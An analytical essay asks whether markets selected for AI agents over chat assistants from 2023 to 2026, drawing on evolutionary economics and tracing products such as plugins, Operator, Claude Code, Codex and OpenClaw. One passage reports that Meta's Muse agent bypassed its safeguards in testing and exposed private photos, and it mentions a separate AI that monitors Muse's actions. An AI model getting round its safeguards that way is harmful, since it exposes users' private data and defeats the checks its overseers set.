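# Did the market select for agency? The shift from chat assistants to AI agents, 2023 to 2026

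## What an AI agent is, and what it means for a market to select

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on files, programs or websites. A chat assistant answers a message and then waits for the next one. In 2023 the leading AI companies mostly sold chat assistants. By 2026 they were selling agents, first to programmers and then to other office workers, and people disagree about why. Some credit the customers, who tried both and preferred agents. Some credit the developers, who trained, promoted and subsidised them. Others think that competition favours agents whatever anyone intends, or that buyers paid for finished work and never cared about agency. The answer bears on the larger question of whether markets tend to turn passive AI systems into goal-directed ones that seek resources.

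### One bug, two products

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax whenever a customer uses a discount code. A programmer pastes the tax function into a chat assistant and describes the fault. The assistant replies that the function computes the tax before it subtracts the discount, and offers a corrected version. She pastes it into her code and runs the shop's tests. Two of them now fail because the invoice page relied on the old order of operations, so she copies the failures into the chat, pastes in the next correction, and repeats this until the tests pass. The assistant writes every line of the repair, but the programmer has to give it the code and the test failures, apply its corrections, and run the tests.

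With an agent, she writes one sentence asking it to fix the wrong tax on discounted orders. The agent searches the code for the places that calculate tax, edits one and runs the tests. It reads the two failures, finds the invoice page, edits that too and runs the tests again. When they pass, it gives her a list of changes to review.

The same language model could sit behind both a chat assistant and an agent. The agent adds software that runs the model in a loop, feeding it the result of each action and prompting it for the next, until the model's output signals that the task is done or some limit ends the run. *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of agents in markets by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, makes the same distinction for research tools. An economist who uses Google Scholar automates retrieval but does the reasoning herself. One who uploads papers for a summary still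 limits the system to the inputs she chose. Google's Deep Research takes an instruction, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and assembles a report, without anyone supervising the steps in between.

People who call one product "more agentic" than another can mean several things, which the tax bug illustrates. They may mean that it uses tools, but a chat assistant that looks up this year's tax rates before answering also does that, and it still waits for the next message. They may mean that it handles longer tasks. The repair might take ten minutes, or the tax logic might run through forty files and take a skilled person a week. Even an agent with little power can work on a long task, such as spending hours tracing the fault with permission only to read. They may mean that it has more permissions, such as to edit files, run commands without asking, or put the corrected code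 on the live site. They may mean that it takes initiative, for example by watching the shop's error log and starting the repair before anyone complains. Finally, they may mean that its goals persist beyond the task. Such an agent would fix the bug, then keep working to make sure the shop charges the correct tax, and hold on to its access to the shop's systems for that purpose. Worries about AI systems that seek resources mostly concern persistent goals, and a rise in tool use is very little evidence of those.

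*Agency* is the degree to which a system pursues a goal over many steps through its own actions. *Autonomy* is how far an agent may act without a person approving its steps. An agent that takes sixty steps and asks before each one has a good deal of agency and almost no autonomy. Developers build the agency and users mostly grant the autonomy, though the division isn't clean. Shahidi and colleagues, for example, treat getting an agent to learn when to act alone and when to defer as a central design problem. At the opposite extreme, tool AI only gives information or advice, and people take every action.

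### Variation, inheritance, unequal growth

To say that a market "selected" agents is to borrow a term from biology, and the term fits only if the conditions for selection hold. Lewontin (1970) stated three such conditions in *The Units of Selection*, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers this perhaps the most commonly cited statement of them. Individuals in a population differ, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations, so the offspring of a prolific type tend to be prolific too. Lewontin stressed how little these conditions require. They specify no mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, and they apply to molecules and whole populations as well as to animals.

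For AI products, variation means competing designs. On the same day, a programmer might choose among a chat window, an editor that suggests the next line, an agent that asks permission before running each command, and an agent that works unattended overnight.

Inheritance in this market happens through copying, as companies imitate rivals' successful features and reuse models. Shahidi and colleagues separate providers that build their own foundation models (the large general-purpose models under nearly all agents), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, from those that adapt someone else's, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra. Philosophers of biology distinguish a replicator, which makes copies of itself, from an interactor, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, meets its environment as a cohesive whole and is acted on directly by selection.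 Models and features play the role of replicators because they spread by copying, while products play the role of interactors because they are what customers use. A product can fail while the model inside it spreads to a dozen others, so counting only products would miss the model's spread.

For Lewontin's condition to hold, companies must copy successful agents, and those copies must also tend to succeed. If they fail as often as copies of a chat assistant do, imitation won't cause a lasting shift in the mix of products.

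Unequal growth means growth in users and in money. The money can come from investors as well as customers, so a product can grow for years while few people pay what it costs. A product can also grow without taking anything from its rivals. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria have more nutrient broth than either can use. If one divides faster, natural selection is occurring, even though the strains don't struggle over food. Agents could likewise gain on chat assistants while chat assistants gain users every month. Conversely, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt, so it should not count as selection pressure by itself.

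### Sorting products and redesigning them

Agents can become common in two ways. Companies that sell agents may outgrow companies that don't, or every company may turn its own chat assistant into an agent. In *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) call the first kind of change *variational*, because the members of a population stay the same while the proportions of the types shift. They call the second kind *transformational*, because each member changes, as every star does when it passes from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf, or as Lamarck's giraffes did by stretching their necks. Selection in the strict sense is variational, so it doesn't include a company rebuilding its chat product as an agent, which is a transformational change.

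In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Alchian (1950) described variational evolution among firms. Levins and Lewontin's claim a generation later that, as far as anyone knew, only living things evolve this way therefore seems too strong. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and someone who saw only them might think them wise. If the petrol moved to another road, the pattern of traffic would change, although no traveller had changed course. In Alchian's phrase, the environment has "adopted" the survivors, who need not have adapted to anything.

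He pointed out that interviews can miss a change in the average firm, which applies to AI companies too. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will change even though no employer reports a change. Similarly, an executive may honestly explain why her company built an agent without explaining why agents spread.

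Alchian's sorting needs many varied participants, however, and frontier AI has few. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-resourced developers can afford to train cutting-edge models. With so few firms, each able to rebuild its product in months, redesign probably explains more of the shift to agents than sorting does. Alchian's full model allows for this by adding deliberate imitation and trial and error. He named imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

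Winter and Nelson (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, simulated firms that carry their capabilities and decision rules from one period to the next while also searching for better ones. The most profitable firms tend to drive out the rest, and success makes further success more likely. A design can therefore spread because the firm behind it is strong. If the richest companies all happen to favour agents, agents will gain ground even where another design would have served customers better. Survival also does not prove that a design is the best available. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing Milton Friedman's claim that natural selection among firms justifies the assumption that they maximise profits. He found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

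AI adds a level that Alchian's firms lacked, which is the training of each model. Training adjusts a single model step by step towards a target, and Hammond and colleagues compare this to the development of one organism. In their comparison, evolution corresponds to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. A model can therefore become more agentic in training before any customer chooses it.

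### A formula for the rate of selection

The strength of selection between two types has a simple measure. Let $A$ be the amount of agent use and $C$ the amount of chat use, and let $g_A$ and $g_C$ be their growth rates. If both grow steadily, then $A = A_0 e^{g_A t}$ and $C = C_0 e^{g_C t}$. Divide one by the other and take logarithms:

$$\ln\frac{A}{C} = \ln\frac{A_0}{C_0} + (g_A - g_C)\,t$$

At any moment, the log of the ratio of agent use to chat use changes at a rate equal to the growth rate of agent use minus that of chat use, even if those growth rates vary over time.

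Lewontin reports an experiment in which Spiegelman and his colleagues grew RNA molecules that an enzyme copied in a test tube. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0, so by the formula the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA doubled about every 3.9 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so both grew faster but their ratio did not change. Rapid growth in agent use therefore does not show selection for agents unless chat use grew more slowly over the same months.

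A rare type also takes a long time to matter. As a hypothetical example, if agent use doubled every six months and chat use doubled every year, the ratio of agent use to chat use would double every year. Agents that started at one-hundredth of chat use would then need between six and seven years to catch up.

The formula measures only outcomes, so it gives the same number whether agents grew because people liked them, because a company gave them away or because a new model made them work. A redesign can also look like selection. If a company has a hundred chat users for every agent user and switches one chat user in a hundred to an agent by changing a default setting, the ratio of agent users to chat users roughly doubles, from 1:100 to 2:99, though the company has gained no customers. The result also depends on the unit. One agent task can involve far more text than one chat reply, so counting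 text will show a steeper shift than counting people.

Chance can also produce a lasting lead. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian concluded that we can't infer an enterprise's merits from its long life without knowing how many enterprises started, so inferring the merits of surviving agents requires counting the abandoned ones as well.

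### Pull, push and capability

Three causes could lie behind a difference in growth rates.

Demand pull is change that comes from what customers want and will pay for. Shahidi and colleagues describe the demand for agents as derived demand: people use an agent to get a gas grill, not to watch it compile price lists. They expect people to delegate when an agent decides better than they would, or when it decides as well or somewhat worse but saves a lot of effort. Agents may also lead people to attempt things they otherwise wouldn't. So customers can create demand pull for agents without valuing agency itself, like our programmer, who wants the tax to be right.

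Developer push is change that comes from what AI companies decide to train, promote and subsidise. Alchian wrote that how common a type becomes depends on the probability that someone offers it to the market and the probability that it survives once offered. Developers largely control the first probability, and they can raise the second for as long as they can fund subsidies.

People may use agents more as models become more capable, even if tastes and promotion don't change. Suppose a repair takes twenty steps and a model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors. It completes the whole repair about 36 per cent of the time, and few programmers would bother using it. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. This small gain per step makes the agent worth using, but it hardly alters a chat assistant's single reply. However, capability is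 hard to separate from push, since models improve at long tasks partly because developers train them to do so.

### What a natural experiment would need

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of market rules by varying them and holding other conditions fixed. Twenty agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Every answer earned money, but one market fined wrong answers and the other charged for output tokens, the units of text a model produces. Bankrupt agents dropped out and were replaced by agents with altered copies of profitable agents' prompts. Over ten runs, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market that fined errors and fell from 37 to 10 per cent in the market that charged for text. No rule in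 the second market penalised accuracy, but agents that wrote less got more sums wrong, so selecting for brevity also lowered accuracy. Agency could spread in the same way, as a side effect of buyers paying only for finished work.

The experimenters also ran a third condition in which they removed agents at random, so prompts varied and passed on their traits without selection. Accuracy drifted from 38 to 67 per cent. With ten runs that rise was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that selection may not account for the whole rise to 94 per cent in the market that fined errors.

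Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 and remove agents at random, so the next best thing is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes conditions for some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. For example, if a court took one agent off the market in a single country over a trademark dispute, programmers there could fairly be compared with programmers across the border, because the dispute did not arise from programmers in that country tiring of agents.

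The shift from chat assistants to agents meets this standard only loosely. Developers released agents when their models had become good enough and they expected people to pay, so the expected outcome helped cause the change in conditions. Capability, prices and promotion then changed together. The products also went on sale to most customers at about the same time, which leaves no large group without access. A researcher can still compare products, kinds of work and dates to see which explanation fits the order of events, but a good fit will rarely rule out the others. Smaller accidents during this period, such as an outage or an abrupt price change that affects only some users, come closer to meeting the standard.

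## The products, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI first let ChatGPT act outside its chat window on 23 March 2023, when it connected ChatGPT to other companies' services through plugins. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month, and hobbyists were soon running it in a loop with AutoGPT, an open-source program. Over the next three and a half years, companies built agents for shopping, programming and office work. They tried shopping first, but agents first became established in programming.

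### Plugins and custom GPTs

A plugin gave ChatGPT a description of an outside service, such as Instacart's grocery ordering or OpenTable's restaurant bookings, and the model chose when to call it during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), users chose which plugins to enable, and a plugin acted on their behalf only at their explicit request. OpenAI limited its own two plugins further. The browser could fetch web pages but not submit forms, so it could not buy anything. The code interpreter ran Python programs on files the user uploaded, without internet access. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because its testers had found ways to send fraudulent emails through plugins that lacked safeguards.

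Few people took to the outside companies' plugins. In June 2023 Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that too few people wanted them. Willison used browsing and the code interpreter every day but had not kept using any outside plugin. He liked Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can get it with a few clicks on the website, while people who don't know find a chat window hard to navigate. OpenAI withdrew plugins in the spring of 2024 but kept web browsing and the code interpreter as ordinary features of ChatGPT.

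OpenAI had already launched a successor, custom GPTs, on 6 November 2023. These were versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build without writing code. A builder supplied instructions and documents, and could add "actions" that linked the GPT to a database or an email account. Without an action, a custom GPT was a chat assistant with standing instructions. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) that GPTs would eventually take on real tasks, as what the field called agents, and that it wanted to move toward that future incrementally.

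The GPT Store, a public marketplace for these creations, opened on 10 January 2024, though OpenAI had promised it for the previous November. Users had already made more than 3 million GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, but that figure doesn't measure how many were used repeatedly. *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom ChatGPT Apps* (2024) reported that builders could not charge for their work at launch. OpenAI had said it would pay them according to how much people used their GPTs, but had given few other details. OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April 2026, and its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described them as an evolution of GPTs. But it offered them to businesses and schools, where teams share agents internally under permissions set by the organisation. The public store was not how agents eventually reached most of their users.

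Start-ups that built gadgets found it harder to try again after a disappointing product. In January 2024 the start-up Rabbit announced the R1, a $199 pocket device, and promised that it would operate its owner's apps on spoken request. When the R1 shipped that spring, it worked with only four services (Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and Midjourney), and reviewers found it unreliable even with those. OpenAI could build a disappointing product into ChatGPT and offer the next version to the same customers, while Rabbit had to persuade people to carry a second device.

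### Agents that operate a screen

Plugins depended on each partner building a connection. On 22 October 2024 Anthropic tried a more general approach, called computer use, in which its model Claude operates the same software people use. Claude receives a screenshot, returns an instruction to move the cursor, click or type, then receives a new screenshot and continues. Anthropic offered computer use only to developers building their own products, so those developers largely decided which actions needed a person's approval.

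Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature error-prone and advised starting with low-risk tasks, because Claude still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9 per cent working from screenshots and 22.0 per cent when given more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8 per cent. Google and Microsoft also previewed agents at the end of 2024, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025).

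OpenAI took the idea to consumers on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent for American subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. It could search, scroll, fill in forms and load a grocery basket by itself. In OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company listed where it had to stop:

- It handed the browser back to the user for logins, payment details and the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.
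- It asked for approval before submitting an order or sending an email.
- It declined banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whom to hire.
- On email and financial sites, the user had to watch it work.

If the user has to log in, enter a card number and approve the order, an agent saves only the clicks in between. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) observed that all the tasks in OpenAI's demonstration were already easy without an agent.

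Six months later, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into a new product, ChatGPT agent, and announced that it would close the separate site. OpenAI published no user numbers for Operator at the time, but its *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) said that many of the requests people had tried with Operator were better suited to deep research, the ChatGPT feature that reads many web pages and writes a report. Many customers were using Operator, which could click and buy, to find information.

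ChatGPT agent combined the two. It had its own virtual computer, with two browsers and a terminal (a window for typed commands), and could produce slides and spreadsheets or repeat a report every Monday. Much like Operator, it asked before purchases, required supervision when sending email and refused bank transfers. OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, also had an agent mode, but Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that its tasks tended to stop after a few minutes.

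### From the next line of code to the whole task

Programmers already had language models in their editors. OpenAI's original Codex model of 2021 powered GitHub Copilot (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI*, 2025), which suggested the next lines of code for the programmer to accept or ignore. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) explains what had to change for the same kind of model to take on a whole task. With code completion, the editor typically picks in advance which parts of the project the model will see, and the model works around the cursor. An agent searches the project itself, as in the sales-tax repair, so it can make connected edits in several files.

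Anthropic released its first coding agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025 (Willison, 2025). It runs in the programmer's terminal and can search code, edit files, write and run tests, and send the changes to GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic promised to keep the programmer "in the loop at every step" and reported that in early testing the tool had finished, in one pass, tasks that would normally take a person more than 45 minutes.

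The new Codex, which OpenAI launched on 16 May 2025 under the old model's name, worked on OpenAI's servers in a sealed copy of the project. Tasks usually took one to thirty minutes, and the programmer could not redirect Codex during a task. At launch it had no internet access while it worked, but OpenAI made access available from 3 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) told users that they still had to review all the code before adding it to the real project. Codex could work without step-by-step approval because its mistakes stayed in the copy. Claude Code worked on the programmer's own machine, where a bad command could do damage at once, so step-by-step approval mattered more.

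Coding agents spread quickly. Robbes and colleagues searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of agent use, such as instruction files written for agents or changes that list an agent as co-author. They estimated that 22 per cent of the projects had used an agent by 21 February 2026, or 29 per cent on a looser count, with rapid growth since March 2025. Their method can count a project on slight evidence, and it misses programmers who switch these signs off. Code completion leaves no such signs, so the method cannot show whether agents replaced it or were used alongside it.

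### Why programming suited agents

Operator and Claude Code came out about a month apart. OpenAI folded Operator into another product within six months, while Claude Code became the basis for a wider family of products. The comparison is loose because they came from different companies and ran on different models, but differences in the kind of work they did could explain much of why the two products fared differently.

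A programmer can check an agent's work easily. If the project has tests, the agent can run them in seconds or minutes and use each failure to guide the next attempt, without a person reading anything. OpenAI trained the model behind Codex on real coding tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, and taught it to rerun tests until they pass. Automatic checks also make it possible to score huge numbers of practice attempts. A dinner booking has no such test. The agent can confirm that the restaurant accepted the reservation, but only the diners can tell whether it was the right restaurant, and they may not know until they sit down.

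Programmers can also undo most mistakes, because their tools keep earlier versions of the code. A bad change wastes the time it takes to notice and discard it, but if an agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong date, the user loses the money.

In Anthropic's test results from October 2024, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 14.9 per cent of the screen tasks in OSWorld. The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty. The same model scored 69.2 per cent on simulated retail customer service and 46.0 per cent on the airline version in TAU-bench, where it could call purpose-built functions instead of finding buttons on a screen. So part of the trouble with shopping agents seems to have been that they had to use websites designed for people.

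However, tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for, and they do not make programming easy to delegate. Robbes and colleagues describe an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers using Cursor, an AI code editor, in early 2025 became 19 per cent less productive, although they believed it had helped. Kumar and colleagues observed 19 developers, who had more success when they split a task into parts than when they delegated it whole, mainly because the agent lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

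The companies also employ many programmers. Anthropic described Claude Code as indispensable to its own team, and OpenAI's engineers were using Codex daily before its release. Both companies had expert users of coding agents on staff, but no similar reason to work on agents for tasks such as ordering groceries.

### How long a task the models could finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

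| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the 214 minutes for GPT-5 may be somewhat too high. METR published the Mythos figure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. The last row is therefore a lower bound and can't be used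 to calculate a growth rate. METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not establish how far the trend had continued, because METR did not consider its own figures robust.

These are the times a skilled person would need for the work, not the times an agent runs. Codex's thirty minutes in 2025 was running time, in which it might finish a job that would take a programmer much longer or fail at one that would take her ten minutes. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. A programmer can run the agent again when the tests fail, but few people would let an agent book a family holiday if half its bookings were wrong.

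The release dates fit the view that model capability determined when products launched. Plugins arrived when the best model could reliably handle only very short tasks, roughly those a user could already do in a few clicks. Claude Code arrived with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about an hour, long enough to fix a real bug. But capability alone does not explain why shopping agents lagged. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI's models could handle software tasks lasting hours, but ChatGPT agent still needed a person to approve every purchase.

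### Office work and errands in 2026

Coding agents reached other office workers partly because programmers had begun using them for other things. Anthropic wrote in *Cowork* (2026) that developers had quickly started using Claude Code for almost everything besides coding. Willison wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026) that he had long called Claude Code a general agent disguised as a developer tool, since so much of what people do on a computer amounts to running commands on files.

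Anthropic launched Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 for subscribers paying at least $100 a month, and within two weeks had opened it to its $20 plan and to businesses. The user gives Cowork access to a folder, and Claude can then sort the files, build a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots, or draft a report from notes. It makes a plan and works through it, asks before any significant action, and cannot open folders the user has not shared. Anthropic warned that Claude can delete files if instructed to, and might misread an instruction.

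Office documents fall somewhere between code and bookings. A poor draft does no harm if someone reads it before it goes out, and a person can restore a spreadsheet from a saved copy. But no test suite can tell whether a report is any good. Even on spreadsheet editing, which can be checked automatically, ChatGPT agent scored 45.5 per cent on the SpreadsheetBench benchmark in July 2025, compared with 71.3 per cent for people.

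OpenAI followed the same path from code to office work. By 2 June 2026, about a fifth of Codex's users were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026). On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which uses Codex technology to gather information from a person's apps and turn it into documents, spreadsheets and web apps. The company claimed in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) that the agent could work on a project for hours, breaking it into steps and finishing them independently. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work for workplace automation* (Tarre, 2026) reported that users can watch its progress, answer its questions and change its direction, and that they approve key actions.

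On 8 September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent for errands, in the United States, with a free version and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Meta built it on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and runs each user's copy on a separate virtual machine in its cloud, so Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It can compare prices, build a grocery list and place the order. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* reports that Muse does "low-risk" tasks without approval but checks with the user before sending an email or completing a purchase. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also describes it as an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas.

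Agents still had the old problems with errands. Finance.ua's *Meta запустила ШІ-агента Muse*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Meta delayed the release from April to strengthen Muse's security and added a separate AI system to monitor its actions. Even so, one employee testing it before launch reported that it had bypassed its safeguards and exposed private photos while trying to identify the toys at a children's party. Another asked it to watch for tickets, but it stopped refreshing the page after 15 minutes and ignored the errors.

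The time agents worked unattended grew much faster than the range of actions they could take without asking. In January 2025, Operator had to ask before sending an email or placing an order, and Muse still had to in September 2026, although the models had improved greatly in between. Developers seem to have judged that mistakes in these actions were still too harmful, or that customers would not yet trust an agent with them.

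By early October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta all offered agents, but far more people still used chat. In late July NDTV carried a report that 10 million people were using Codex and ChatGPT Work, while ChatGPT as a whole had more than 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT had added 500 million of those weekly users in about a year, according to The Decoder's *New Top 100 AI list shows a maturing market*.

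## The view that customers chose agents

The simplest explanation for the shift is that customers preferred agents as soon as agents worked. People usually want a bug fixed or an inbox cleared, and even perfect advice from a chat assistant leaves them to do the work. If an agent does the job at a similar price and with similar reliability, most people will pick it. A company that sells only advice will then lose customers until it builds an agent too.

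Users made much the same argument. In a post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw*, Rahul Sood wrote of the open-source agent OpenClaw, "You want it to actually do things, not just talk about doing things." Sood meant this partly as a warning, because an agent that does things can also run any command on its owner's computer. Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old retired electronics worker in Beijing, hoped OpenClaw would organise his knowledge of his industry better than chatbots could, according to Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026).

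The companies describe agents in similar terms. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a 2025 conference that Google's browser agent would "get stuff done for you", and Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year. These statements are weak evidence of demand, because a company that sold agents for its own reasons would say the same.

Both quotations appear in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies must stop building ever more powerful AI. The supplement explains the pursuit of agents as the companies themselves might: "Their users want it." Agreement from such hostile critics carries some weight, but less than it seems to, because user demand helps Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies won't settle for tool AI. They also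 mention excited investors, who could fund agents that customers never asked for.

Better evidence would come from agents that users built or spread before any large developer promoted them. Three possible examples date from 2020, 2023 and 2026.

### GPT-3 at the command line

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside developers send text to its language model GPT-3 and build programs around the replies. Within weeks someone had reportedly connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Developers built so many other things with it that the newsletter Dynamically Typed devoted a whole issue to them, *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm*.

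*nlsh*, a small program by paruljain, uses GPT-3 to turn a typed request such as "what is the dns config?" into a Linux command. Each request produces one command, so the program has hardly any agency, but it saves the user from looking the command up. Its public history has six saved revisions, which suggests a brief experiment more than a tool with a following.

In a later experiment, *Giving ChatGPT access to a real terminal..?*, a script ran the commands ChatGPT wrote and sent back the results so that the model could correct its mistakes. ChatGPT made up terminal output, rarely tried a second command after the first failed, and kept replying that it had no access to a computer. The experimenter concluded that it could not do the job but expected that some later version would. A few programmers wanted agents before any company sold them, but it is impossible to tell from projects this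 small how many other people did.

### AutoGPT

AutoGPT reached far more people. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, released it in March 2023. A user typed in a goal, and the program prompted GPT-4 in a loop to break the goal into subtasks and work through them. Fortune (2023) was already covering AutoGPT in mid-April. It eventually gathered more than 157,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub and 50,000 members on the chat service Discord, according to OpenUK's *Toran Bruce Richards*.

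AutoGPT's use did not keep pace with its GitHub stars. According to a March 2026 essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly, its agents got stuck in loops, hallucinated and ran up large bills, and people soon stopped using them. Each pass through the loop made another paid request to GPT-4, so an agent that kept repeating a failed step cost its owner money without making progress.

AutoGPT had about 188,000 stars in the autumn of 2026 and was gaining some 200 a week, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. People rarely remove a star, so the total reflects how many were ever interested and doesn't show how many have left. Some of the new stars may come from people who use the current version, since developers still work on the project, but the star count doesn't separate them from people who never use it.

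### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the strongest case for the demand view. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer with no paid product to promote, published it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. He built the prototype in an hour because he "was annoyed that it didn't exist", as he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, and was soon losing up to $10,000 a month on servers (Roytburg, 2026, *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*).

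OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and sends them to whichever company's model the owner has chosen. By default, a timer also starts it every 30 minutes to check for scheduled tasks, so it can act when nobody has sent a message.

*Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw drew little attention until late January 2026, when someone posted it on Hacker News, a site where programmers share links. O'Reilly reports that it then gained 25,000 stars in one day. By early February it had 145,000, and its site had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. Willison found the adoption especially striking because OpenClaw was awkward to set up. So many hobbyists bought Mac Minis to run it on a separate computer that the model sold out. Users also wrote add-ons, called skills, and *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*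 (2026) counted more than 5,700.

People used OpenClaw to sort email, manage calendars and run scripts. O'Reilly's essayist had it write code, run his team's daily stand-up meetings and put software on Amazon's servers. Others may have enjoyed the setup itself. Mowshowitz repeats a joke about people who buy a $600 computer so that an assistant can "streamline" an empty calendar, and he calls automating your life great fun even if it takes more time than it saves. If many early users felt that way, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of whether an accountant would let an agent handle her invoices.

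OpenClaw spread for only a few weeks before large companies got behind it. On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, which now supports the foundation that took over the project. In March OpenClaw became a craze in China, where people called using it "raising lobsters". Tencent held events to help people install it, and The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* reports that dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools within weeks. They had a reason to encourage the craze, because users pay for the tokens an agent consumes and often rent a server to run it on, as Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) points out. The companies followed the users, which fits the demand view, but from March onward the numbers reflect promotion as well as demand.

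### How long people kept it

The most detailed evidence on what users thought of OpenClaw comes from *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026). Ma, Yang and colleagues collected Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 and used a language model to pick out 73,093 first-person accounts, labelling each for what its writer cared about and whether the writer got it. Writers got what they cared about in 77 per cent of posts about pursuing their own goals while the agent worked, but in 35 per cent of posts about what the agent consumed and what that cost. Users who described a gain often mentioned saving time rather than getting better results. That is close to the demand argument, because the time saved is the time it takes to carry out advice.

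Ma and colleagues also report that people rarely stopped using the agent after repeated failures. They switched to another model or gave the agent easier tasks. But this finding rests on a close reading of only 20 excerpts, and people who have given up on OpenClaw have little reason to keep posting about it. The study can't be used to calculate a retention rate because it counts posts rather than people.

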